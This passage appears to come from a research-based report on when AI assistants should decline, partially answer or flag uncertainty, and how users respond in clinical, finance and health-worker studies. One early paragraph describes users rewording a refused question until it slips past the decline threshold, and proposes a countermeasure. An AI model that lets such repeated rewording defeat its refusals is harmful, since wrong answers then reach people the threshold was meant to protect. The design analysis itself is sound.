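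Users can also get past a threshold by rewording a question until the system answers. If the system should decline a question but each wording has an independent 30% chance of passing, three attempts have a 66% chance of producing an answer. The designer can limit this by comparing the lowest score from all the attempts with the threshold.

A single threshold can meet its overall target while failing one group badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are in English and 100 are in Swahili, and the system gives wrong answers to 18 of the English questions and 12 of the Swahili ones. The overall error rate meets a 3% target, but the rate is 2% for English and 12% for Swahili. The signal may also be too low in Swahili, in which case the system declines questions it could have answered correctly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposed a separate threshold for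 each category of object a system had to recognise, and designers can do the same for languages or groups of users.

Each extra threshold needs its own labelled questions. To guarantee a 3% limit with the conformal rule, a designer needs at least 33 questions in each language, even if the system answers all of them correctly. In practice, the designer needs several hundred to keep the system from declining far too often. Such questions are hardest to find in languages with few speakers online.

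Equal error rates may not be the right aim, because groups also differ in what they can fall back on. With *k* at 3, the rule sets a threshold of 95% for someone who can ask a free expert and 60% for someone who would otherwise guess. People without a doctor would then receive less reliable answers than people with one, though they would still be better off than if the system had declined. A designer may reasonably find that hard to defend in public. Giving people without a doctor access to a pharmacist would raise *v*, and so raise the threshold for answering them.

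## What people do when the system declines all or part of a question

Researchers usually use simulation to evaluate systems that can decline to answer. They collect people's decisions and the system's answers on the same cases separately, then combine them, using the person's decision wherever the system would have declined and the system's answer otherwise. This assumes that people who learn that the system has declined will decide as they would have without it. The scores in the 1,000-question example depend on the same assumption if the designer estimates the fallback from people who have no assistant. For instance, the people without AI in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues often chose not to answer, but none of them had just seen an assistant decline.

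A refusal can change a decision because people draw conclusions from it. They may decide that the question is hard and think longer, or they may assume that a possibility the system left out isn't worth considering. Experiments have found signs of both.

### When part of the answer is missing

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested partial answers on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read about real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. It has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient may have any combination of these, and each is treated differently, so the clinicians had to decide separately about antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

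Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 of the clinicians, the AI gave a score from 0 to 100 for every cause. For the other 134, it gave scores for some causes and displayed "the model defers to you" for others. Before continuing, these 134 had to confirm that the message meant the AI might or might not believe the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

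The table covers only the predictions that the AI withheld from one group. It shows missed treatments as a share of the decisions where the patient needed treatment, and unnecessary treatments as a share of the decisions where the patient didn't.

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Missed treatments | Unnecessary treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
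| Same predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions prevented almost all of the extra unnecessary treatments they had caused, but none of the extra missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, and Jabbour and colleagues point out that in this illness a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

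The evidence is less clear for diagnosis, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these items correctly when working alone, 53% when shown the wrong predictions and 62% when the predictions were withheld, so accuracy recovered almost completely. With the predictions withheld, they missed more diagnoses than they had alone (46% against 39%), but that difference could be chance. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for part of the change from that baseline.

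The clinicians may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or they may have thought more readily of the causes that had scores on the screen than of the one that didn't. In either case, a correct explanation at the start didn't prevent the problem.

Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice missed 43% of needed treatments when the AI deferred, compared with 30% when they worked alone. Among those who had used one, the figures were 37% and 35%. The researchers did not test the difference between the two groups for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. If experience is the reason, the problem will be worst just after a new product is released, when no users have learned what it means when the system defers.

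No real system could choose what to withhold as well as this one did, because the researchers used each patient's actual diagnosis to choose. They withheld 28 of the AI's 135 predictions, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong. A system that relies on a confidence signal would withhold more right predictions. On the items where the AI was mostly right, clinicians made the right decision 76% of the time alone and 81% with its predictions, so withholding a right prediction lowers accuracy by about five points. Withholding a wrong one raises accuracy by about five points. Roughly, then, at least half of the withheld predictions must be wrong to avoid lowering accuracy overall. If the deferral message itself also lowers accuracy by seven points, as it may have done here, the required share rises to about 70%. In the 1,000-question example, only half of the declined answers would have been wrong.

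Withholding doubtful predictions still led to the most correct decisions overall in this experiment. Clinicians used the remaining predictions just as well when others were missing, making the right decision on 83% of those items. If we weight the results to match all 135 predictions, clinicians made about 73% of decisions correctly without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the doubtful ones withheld. A designer who looked only at that average would not notice that patients were missing treatments they needed.

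### When the whole answer is missing

When an AI declined a whole question, people did slightly better than the simulation assumption predicts. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI had deferred to humans. For a quarter of the photographs, people saw no message, and for the rest they saw that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

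People judging photographs were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message, and 61.9% of the time when they saw only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people assumed the deferred photographs were difficult and concentrated harder. Seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average (57.8% with it, 60.2% without). On photographs the AI had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

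The experiment also shows how much a designer can overestimate people's accuracy on the questions a system declines. Individual volunteers had been right about 96% of the time on the broader set of photographs that the researchers used to set up the system, but participants were right only about 60% of the time on the photographs the system deferred to them. This was partly because people and the AI tended to find the same photographs hard. The researchers had also picked the 80 photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half, which made them harder than usual.

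A deferral notice may have helped here because the system gave no other answer, so people had to consider the whole question. In the hospital cases, it may have caused omissions because the clinicians also saw scores for other causes and could treat those while passing over the one without a score. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

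Participants in both experiments had to decide for themselves. They couldn't ask another chatbot, call a colleague or drop the question, so the results describe only one of the four responses open to an ordinary user.

### What refusals do to the answers people still get

When an AI declines some questions, people may treat its answers to others differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Every question had two good options, and the advice always favoured one of them.

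About half of the participants had an AI that advised on every decision. The researchers told the others that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. They picked two of this group's eight decisions at random, and on those the AI displayed "No advice available." Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

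Among the quarter of participants who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% with the AI that sometimes declined and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, it was 68.1% and 73.4%. The lower acceptance of the declining AI in this second group could be chance, but the difference between how the two groups responded probably isn't. If both versions had the same mix of users, average acceptance was about 64% in each, so a test of the average alone would have found no effect.

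Occasional refusals seem to have kept confident users from losing interest in the advice. On questions they had first answered wrong, users who received constant advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. With occasional refusals, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the drop under constant advice to the effort of weighing so much of it, but by their own estimate, reduced effort accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points.

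Accepting more advice didn't always lead to better decisions, because some participants only switched from one good option to the other. However, an exploratory analysis suggests that confident users' final answers also improved relative to everyone else's. The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it couldn't do harm. If the assistant were sometimes wrong, the same change would lead confident users to accept more errors too.

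Wolczynski and colleagues recommend consistent advice for people who depend on guidance. This is reasonable when the advice is always good, but those people are the least able to spot a bad answer, and a real system would withhold the answers most likely to be wrong instead of choosing them at random. Suppose users of the 1,000-question system ignored 5% of the 850 answers it gave and took no action on those questions. They would lose about 41 right actions and avoid one wrong one. If a wrong action does five times as much harm as a right one does good, declining would still score 484, against 400 for answering everything. If the harm and the good are equal, declining would score 760, against 800 for answering everything, whereas the two tied when users followed every answer.

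### Two assistants in daily use

In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) describe AVA, an assistant that answers policy questions from World Bank reports. They offered it to over 2,200 people in 116 countries, who were free to stop using it. A separate model compares each draft answer with the reports. If the reports don't support the answer well enough, AVA replies that it doesn't know, explains why, and suggests a better question or a related topic with more evidence in the reports.

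At first, AVA could draw on only about 50 reports and declined between 40% and 70% of queries. Some users switched to other tools. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, AVA declined fewer than 10% of queries, although the researchers had not relaxed its standard of evidence.

In 20 interviews, most AVA users said they preferred an honest refusal to a guess. Some reworded the question and tried again, and one took a refusal as a sign of a gap in the research. Others saw refusals as a limitation of the product. One said that if AVA kept refusing, "I'm just going to go and use Google."

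Karnatak and colleagues gave a randomly chosen four-fifths of registrants immediate access to AVA and made the rest wait. In the final survey, people with access reported saving no more time than people without it. Users who came back for several sessions reported saving more time than those who came once, but this is weak evidence because people who found AVA useful had more reason to return. Only 243 of the 2,212 people with access and 121 of the 552 without it completed the survey. The researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

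ASHABot (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) served people with less training and more urgent questions. They were community health workers in India, who start with three to four weeks of training and advise families on pregnancy, vaccination and childcare. ASHABot runs on WhatsApp and answers from official manuals and other documents. When it finds no answer there, it says it doesn't know and forwards the question to several of the nurse-midwives who supervise the workers. If at least three agree on an answer, it sends their answer to the worker.

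Over 107 days, 20 workers asked ASHABot 1,612 clinical questions, and it replied "I don't know" to 264 of them (16.4%). The supervisors agreed on an answer to 19 of those. For the other 245 (92.8%), the workers never received the promised second answer. The answers that did come took 59 hours on average, and by then the worker had usually found one elsewhere.

Workers responded to refusals differently depending on how urgent the question was. One who had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup asked a more senior health officer, who reassured her. Another, who wanted a list of hospitals offering free treatment under a government scheme, asked three times and then sent families to the two hospitals she already knew. A third, curious about exercise in pregnancy, did not pursue the question. These responses are sensible, but the researchers interviewed only active users and did not compare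 the quality of workers' decisions with and without the assistant.

### More trust and less checking

ASHABot's refusals increased workers' trust in the answers it gave. Workers liked that it either gave them accurate information or replied that it didn't know. Many had at first tested it on questions they could already answer, or compared its answers with handbooks and doctors' advice. As they found the answers to be correct, they checked less often. They also said that if the assistant's answer differed from a supervisor's, they would be more inclined to believe the assistant. Before its release, two doctors had given its answers average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%, so the workers probably left some wrong answers unchecked.

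AVA's users also took its refusals as evidence that it didn't make things up. They still opened citations, but mostly for claims that were surprising, counterintuitive or numerical. Checking only those claims would miss an error that sounded plausible and contained no number.

Greater trust makes little difference to users who already follow every answer without checking, and they benefit from refusals if the system really does withhold its wrong answers. The risk is to users who used to check and now stop. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, 30% of users check, and a check catches 80% of errors. Then 7.6% of answers lead to a wrong action. If declining cuts the error rate among the remaining answers to 3%, users are better off even if they all stop checking. But if the confidence signal is poor and the error rate falls only to 8%, refusals make things slightly worse once nobody checks, because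 8% of answers then lead to a wrong action. If only 10% of users had been checking, the starting figure would have been 9.2%, and even the poor signal would have helped.

People may also trust the system to avoid errors that its refusals were not designed to prevent. ASHABot declined when its documents held no answer, but this could not prevent errors caused by mistakes in the documents. In the pilot, field staff marked nine of its answers as inaccurate, and three of those errors came from discrepancies in government-approved material, such as inconsistent doses. A designer who adds refusals should therefore measure the error rate of the remaining answers before telling anyone that the system declines whenever it can't answer correctly.

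### What a refusal should say

If the system withholds part of an answer, it should state which part is missing and what that part could change. Suppose someone on a blood thinner asks whether they can take ibuprofen, and the system has support for the usual dose but not for any claim about the combination. If it gives only the dose, the person may conclude that the combination is safe, much as the clinicians seem to have passed over the causes without scores. Adding that it has "no information" about the combination may not be enough, since the clinicians had a clear message and still missed more treatments.

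It is safer to give a partial answer only when the missing part couldn't reverse the decision. Here it could, so the system should also withhold the dose and tell the person not to take ibuprofen until a pharmacist has confirmed that it is safe with their blood thinner. That gives someone who won't look anything up something safe to do. The right interim instruction depends on the question. Telling the person with epilepsy who has missed a tablet to "do nothing until you hear back" could be dangerous. If the system can't support any interim instruction, it should at least explain that waiting carries a risk. These recommendations go beyond what the experiments tested, so a team should try them on users before relying on them.

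A refusal shouldn't include the system's best guess. When Bondi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction for photographs it had deferred on, their accuracy fell, even though some of the messages said that the AI had deferred. A user who doesn't check answers and reads "I can't be sure, but it's probably fine" has received an answer. Labelling an answer as uncertain is a different design, which a team should test separately.

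The system should also explain why it is declining, because the reason determines what the user can do next:

- If the user has left out a fact, the system should ask for it. For the person with the headache, that means the time and size of the first dose.
- If the system may have misunderstood, it should show how it interpreted the question. When ASHABot couldn't answer a voice message, it displayed its transcription so that workers could correct it. Some workers lost confidence in voice messages when they saw the mistakes, which was a reasonable response.
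- If the system has no reliable source, it should say so and direct the user to someone who can answer. Inviting the user to rephrase would only encourage them to keep trying until a weak answer gets past the threshold.

Tone matters mainly because it may affect whether people stay long enough to read the next step. One AVA user found "I don't know" rude and wanted the assistant to suggest what he might have meant. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared ways of refusing requests on safety grounds and found that people reacted worst to a bare refusal, somewhat better to one with an explanation, and best to partial help. These ratings measure only how a refusal feels. A team that chose its refusals by user ratings could end up with the riskier design, because a partial answer led clinicians to miss treatments.

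### Where to send people, and who should answer

A referral is useful only if the person can get an answer before they have to act. Someone with a headache at midnight needs the number of a pharmacy helpline that is open now. If they are only told to ask their pharmacist, they still have to find one. People who turned to AI because they couldn't afford or get an appointment need a referral to a free service that doesn't require an appointment.

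Karnatak and colleagues propose sending some users to another AI tool. The assistant would explain why it was declining, suggest a type of tool, and write a better prompt for the user to paste into it. This makes sense for brainstorming, their example, but much less for a factual question from someone who won't check the reply. In the 1,000-question example, sending users to a weaker chatbot scored worse than answering everything.

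Sending the question to a human expert scored best in that example, but only because the pharmacist dealt with all 150 declined questions. If experts answered just 7.2% of them, as in ASHABot, and users handled the rest alone, the score with wrong actions weighted at five would fall from 810 to about 541, barely above the 520 with no experts. Designers should therefore estimate the benefit of experts from the share of declined questions they answer in time, not from the number who have signed up.

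ASHABot's logs and interviews show why so few answers came back. Supervisors accepted 1,491 of its 6,915 requests to take a question, and they received no payment or other reward for this extra work. Some ignored questions they couldn't answer because they feared that colleagues would judge them. Others received a question about a dose that didn't specify whether the patient was the mother or the newborn, and they had no way to ask. Questions received an average of 2.28 responses, but at least three supervisors had to agree on an answer. None of the supervisors replied after 5 p.m.

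Most of these problems have a practical remedy. An organisation can pay people to answer questions and schedule them for the hours when users ask. It can also let them send a question back to the user or decline it privately. For most questions, one qualified person who replies within minutes will probably do more good than three who have to agree, and the team can reserve second opinions for answers that could cause serious harm. However, nobody tested a single-responder version of ASHABot. The researchers had required agreement because the supervisors had limited medical training.

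The number of refusals determines how many staff the service needs. If an assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, declines 5% of them, and an expert spends six minutes on each, the experts will need 50 hours a day. If the organisation can pay for only 20 hours, they can answer 200 of the 500 questions. The team should send experts the questions where their answers would prevent the most harm, which won't always be the ones on which the system is least confident. It also has to set the threshold for declining the remaining questions assuming that those users will get no expert help.

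Users also need to know how long they will wait. A system that promises an answer and delivers it 59 hours later could leave users worse off than one that promises nothing, because some will put off finding help elsewhere. If nobody is available in time, the system should tell users so immediately and give the next best option.

A follow-up message could reach some of the people who do nothing after a refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users and clinicians discussed refusals in mental health conversations, and participants wanted the assistant to check back after declining instead of ending the conversation. If the person hadn't called anyone, the assistant could encourage them to pause and call. This would also suit the question about a missed epilepsy tablet.

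### Finding out where people went instead

A refusal that sends people to a less careful tool can look like a success in the system's records, because the system has given one fewer wrong answer. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* moved to Gemini after ChatGPT refused, and AVA's users mentioned Google and Perplexity. The system can't record what those other tools told people or what people did next.

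The system can record some warning signs. Karnatak and colleagues recommend tracking the refusal rate along with how often users reword a question, abandon it or come back later. Each sign is ambiguous by itself. A user who abandons a medication question may have called a pharmacist, and one who rewords a question may be adding a missing fact or trying to get past the system's threshold for declining.

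Comparing refused users with everyone else would mislead too, because people who receive refusals tend to ask different questions. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in language models' replies. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the difference in what users do next is a fair estimate of the refusal's effect. In public logs from 15 models, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue for about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely. The others showed no clear effect. For one model, refusals appeared to increase use, which Kireyev traced to persistent users repeating the refused request.

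The method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so most teams could afford to run it on their own logs. But it measures whether people keep using the assistant, so it can miss those who stay but also ask another chatbot the same question. These refusals also include requests the models declined for any reason, not just questions they couldn't answer reliably.

A team has to ask or watch people to learn where they went after a refusal. It can contact a sample of users a day or two later and ask what they did and who answered their question. A smaller group of volunteers could install software that records which sites they visit next, as participants did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. In AVA's final survey, only 24% of people who had used AVA said they had also used another AI service in the past week, compared with 80% of those still waiting for access. This suggests AVA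 often replaced other tools, but the survey didn't cover what people did with the questions AVA had declined, and people who had given up on AVA may have been less likely to reply.

The team can then run a sample of its declined questions through the tools that people turned to and grade the answers. This gives the fallback value needed for the threshold rule. With wrong actions weighted at three, that rule set the threshold at 75% for users who do nothing after a refusal. If 30% of them instead asked a chatbot that was right 40% of the time, and acted on its answers, the threshold would drop to about 65%, and the system should answer some questions it had been declining.

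## Showing uncertainty to people who will not follow it up

An uncertainty display, unlike a refusal, leaves the answer on the screen. Users who respond by looking the answer up may gain a lot from the display. Users who won't look it up can only follow the answer or drop it. If they drop it, they are in the same position as if the system had refused, so for these users a warning works as a refusal that some of them ignore.

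### Between answering and declining

In the 1,000-question example, suppose the system answers everything but puts a warning on the 150 answers it is least certain of, half of which are right. Suppose also that users drop 30% of the flagged answers and can't tell which are right. They avoid 22.5 errors but lose 22.5 right answers. If they do as well alone on those 45 questions as they did after a refusal, they get 13.5 right, get 13.5 wrong and do nothing about 18.

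| Design | Right | Wrong | No action | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Warn on 150, users drop 30% of them | 891 | 91 | 18 | 800 | 436 |
| Decline 150, users left alone | 870 | 70 | 60 | 800 | 520 |

At *k* = 5, users drop 30% of flagged answers, so the warning provides 30% of the benefit of declining. If answering everything had been the better design, the warning would have done 30% of the harm of declining. A warning that people heed at random can never outperform the better of those two designs.

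To do better, people have to drop wrong flagged answers more often than right ones. The *follow ratio* is the rate at which they follow right flagged answers divided by the rate at which they follow wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell the two apart. In the example, with *k* at 5, the ratio has to exceed about 1.7 for warning to do better than declining. If people followed half of the wrong flagged answers, they would have to follow at least 87% of the right ones.

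### Confidence labels and marked words

Confidence labels on their own seem to have little effect on what people believe. *When Should I Trust This?* showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. People rated answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked low confidence at 3.62. The study found no sign that the labels had a larger effect on the medical question. It measured opinions, not decisions, but a difference of 0.15 points seems unlikely to make many people disregard an answer.

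People also disagree about what "confidence" means. In interviews for the same paper, some of the eight participants took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Users who read it that way would skip checking an answer that nobody has checked.

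More detailed displays have not clearly led to better decisions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, a third a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth the answer with doubtful words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web before choosing between two possible answers.

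| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Follow ratio | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 1.6 | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 1.4 | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82% | 52% | 1.6 | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 1.5 | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could be chance. Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, although a warning is supposed to lower it. If the AI had been wrong 9% of the time instead of half the time, and people had behaved the same way, shading would have given the best results of the four. But it would have done so by making people more willing to accept answers in general, which a designer could achieve without warnings.

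The step-by-step display reduced checking. People opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the checks weren't catching many errors. One participant who reported verifying carefully and felt very confident got only half the questions right. People who saw the step-by-step display or the single score were less confident in their own final answers than people who saw neither, although they were no more accurate.

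The displays differed in the source of their signal as well as their level of detail. The shading came from the probabilities the model gave to its words, while the other two displays used the confidence the model stated. Villavicencio and colleagues did not correct the model's overconfidence, because they wanted to test the signals that current systems provide, so a better signal might have helped. The participants, none of whom worked in medicine, also had little knowledge of their own to check the answers against.

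### When people have a view of their own

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people for tasks that needed reasoning rather than specialist knowledge. Participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question without help, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

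One group saw only the advice. Another saw the same disclaimer under every piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw the reasoning but not the direct answer. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own, using the ratios the researchers reported.

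| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Follow ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Direct answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer raised the ratio by more than chance would easily explain. It appeared under both good and bad advice, so people could not use it to tell which advice was wrong. They also could not easily follow its instruction, because Bo and colleagues had chosen tasks that were hard to solve with a search engine. The disclaimer probably made people compare the advice with the answer they had just worked out.

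That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to two logic questions, and the improvement in the ratio (*p* = .04) is one of 36 comparisons the researchers reported. The disclaimer did not significantly raise the ratio on the jars task, and none of the versions significantly improved final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and millions of users have already seen such a line under every chatbot reply.

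With highlighting, people followed wrong advice less often by 18 percentage points and right advice less often by 14, although the second drop could be due to chance. If both drops are real, highlighting improves users' choices about whether to follow advice only when at least 44% of the advice that contradicts them is wrong. Withholding the direct answer had a similar drawback in the jar task, where people had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%.

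Everyone in this experiment had already answered the question, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may itself reduce overreliance. Most people who ask an assistant about a drug interaction have no answer of their own to fall back on.

### A warning that makes people ask again

Highlighting worked much better in an experiment where people could fix the error by asking the same tool a second question. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. They all used a search tool built on GPT-3, a much older model. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements in red when the model gave them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other measurements in green.

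The first two comparisons were easy, and all three groups did well. On the third, the tool often answered the first query with a wrong measurement. Only 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who saw red and green.

Most of the improvement came from people asking the tool again. Of the 31 people with highlighting who began the third task by asking for the full comparison, 15 asked a useful follow-up question. Of the 19 who began that way without highlighting, only 2 did so on either the second or the third task. The follow-ups worked because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the tool correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. In an ordinary product, the second reply might repeat the mistake.

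If a second query often corrects a doubtful number, the system could make better use of the signal by running that query itself before it replies. All users would then benefit, including the half who saw a red number and didn't ask again.

The signal in this experiment also marked a few numbers that determined the answer. A reader of a long medical explanation with dozens of shaded words has to work out which ones matter. Some participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues called the shading "visual noise".

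### How strongly to word a hedge

Earlier research on verbal hedges found clearer benefits. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Those who saw expressions of uncertainty overrelied less and answered more medical questions correctly. These effects were stronger with first-person wording than with the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…". A plain sentence may be harder to miss and easier to interpret than a bar or a percentage.

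Small changes in wording can determine whether people use an answer at all. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of people who relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
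| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

A designer could use wording like this to make users treat a warning almost like a refusal or almost like a plain answer. But if nearly everyone drops an answer that starts with "I'm not completely sure", the system might as well decline and use the space to say where the user can get help. In the middle of the range, "pretty sure" and "fairly sure", which a developer might treat as interchangeable, differ by 16 points. If a language model generates its own hedges, they will vary from one answer to the next, and so will the number of people who act on its answers, without anyone having decided this.

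### Learning what the numbers mean

People might learn to correct for a system that is always overconfident. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They had to say whether the AI was right, which it was half the time. The numbers of dots were equal, so participants could only do well by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

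| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred correctly | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to adjust when the AI's confidence was too high or too low. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and only 19% by the end. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Of the people who saw it, 44% failed to learn it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

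The participants learned because they found out after every round whether they had been right. Someone who doesn't check an assistant's answers rarely gets this feedback. Li and Steyvers point out that learning would probably be harder if the feedback came late or not at all.

Errors were also unusually common, with about 25 in 50 rounds. If an assistant is wrong 9% of the time, a user would need feedback on about 280 answers to see 25 errors. Confidence separated right from wrong answers unusually well, so a perfect judge could have been correct 97% of the time. If it separated them less well, the user would learn less from each piece of feedback. An update to the model could also make what the user had learned out of date.

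So the developer should recalibrate the numbers before any user sees them. Where people use a tool every day for similar decisions, a short practice session with immediate marking might also help. However, Li and Steyvers did not test whether the learning lasts beyond one session or carries over to other tasks.

### Who the advice seems to come from

Changing the apparent source of advice can alter how many people follow it, even if the system doesn't mention uncertainty. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed mocked-up chatbot replies to 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. Each worker saw four replies and said whether she would follow the advice. Two replies dealt with routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two with harder situations, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth. About half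 of the advice was wrong.

On routine questions, the workers said they would follow 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice. These are averages across four versions of the chatbot, and the results differed greatly between versions. One version gave only the information, another said what most health workers in the area did, a third told a story about a fellow worker, and a fourth cited health department guidelines.

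| Framing | Routine: followed right advice | Routine: followed wrong advice | Harder: followed right advice | Harder: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
| What most workers do | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| A fellow worker's story | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Health department | 91% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

Each framing received only about 30 responses per question type, so most of these figures are very imprecise. But the difference between the last two rows is too large to dismiss. Across both question types, the percentages correspond to participants following 34 of 36 wrong replies when they were presented as a fellow worker's story, and 2 of 25 when they came from the health department. None of the confidence displays had an effect close to this.

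Workers also liked the more dangerous version best. They chose the storytelling chatbot in 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions, and the health department chatbot in 11 of 61. They found the health department chatbot stiff, but several said its tone made them stop and compare the advice with what they knew.

The safer lesson is to avoid presenting advice as a friend's experience, especially when the system isn't sure of it. The findings don't justify making assistants sound official. These workers had trained on the health department's guidelines, so they were well placed to notice when a reply misstated them. A patient who has never read the guidelines might find wrong advice more convincing if it seemed to come from the government. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test patients, and they recorded what workers said they would do, not what they did. A real product should also cite a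 guideline only when the answer comes from it.

### What people conclude from a missing warning

A warning on some answers can change how people see the rest. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. People who saw the warnings judged the unmarked headlines to be more accurate than a group who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. Readers couldn't tell whether an unmarked headline had passed a check or had never been checked. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which removed the ambiguity, the effect disappeared.

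An assistant that flags only its doubtful answers creates the same ambiguity. The shading in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues may have raised agreement because people took unshaded words as confirmed, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Whether the effect does harm depends on how well the system flags its errors. In the 1,000-question example, the 850 unflagged answers contain 25 errors. If 20% of users would have checked those answers, and a check catches 80% of errors, their checks would have stopped 4 errors. If the flags lead these users to stop checking unflagged answers, people act on those 4 errors, but the flags keep people from acting on up to 22.5 others.

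Flags do more harm than good when the signal behind them is poor. Suppose the 150 flagged answers contain only 20 of the system's 100 errors. If people drop 30% of the flagged answers, they avoid at most 6 errors. The other 80 errors carry no flag, and the checks that people no longer make would have stopped 12.8 of them. The flags most harm the users who were most careful before, while users who already followed every unflagged answer are no worse off.

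Marking the reliable answers too would remove the ambiguity, as it did with the headlines. The red and green display in the car experiment did at least as well as red alone. But some users will take a green mark to mean that someone has verified the answer. The designer should use green marks only where the measured error rate is low enough for people to act on the answer without checking, and should state that unmarked answers are unchecked.

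### When to warn instead of declining

The follow ratio a warning needs depends on what users would do after a refusal. Let *p* now be the share of flagged answers that are right, with *v* the value of the fallback as before. If people who drop a flagged answer do as well as they would after a refusal, warning beats declining when

follow ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((*k* + *v*) / (1 − *v*)).

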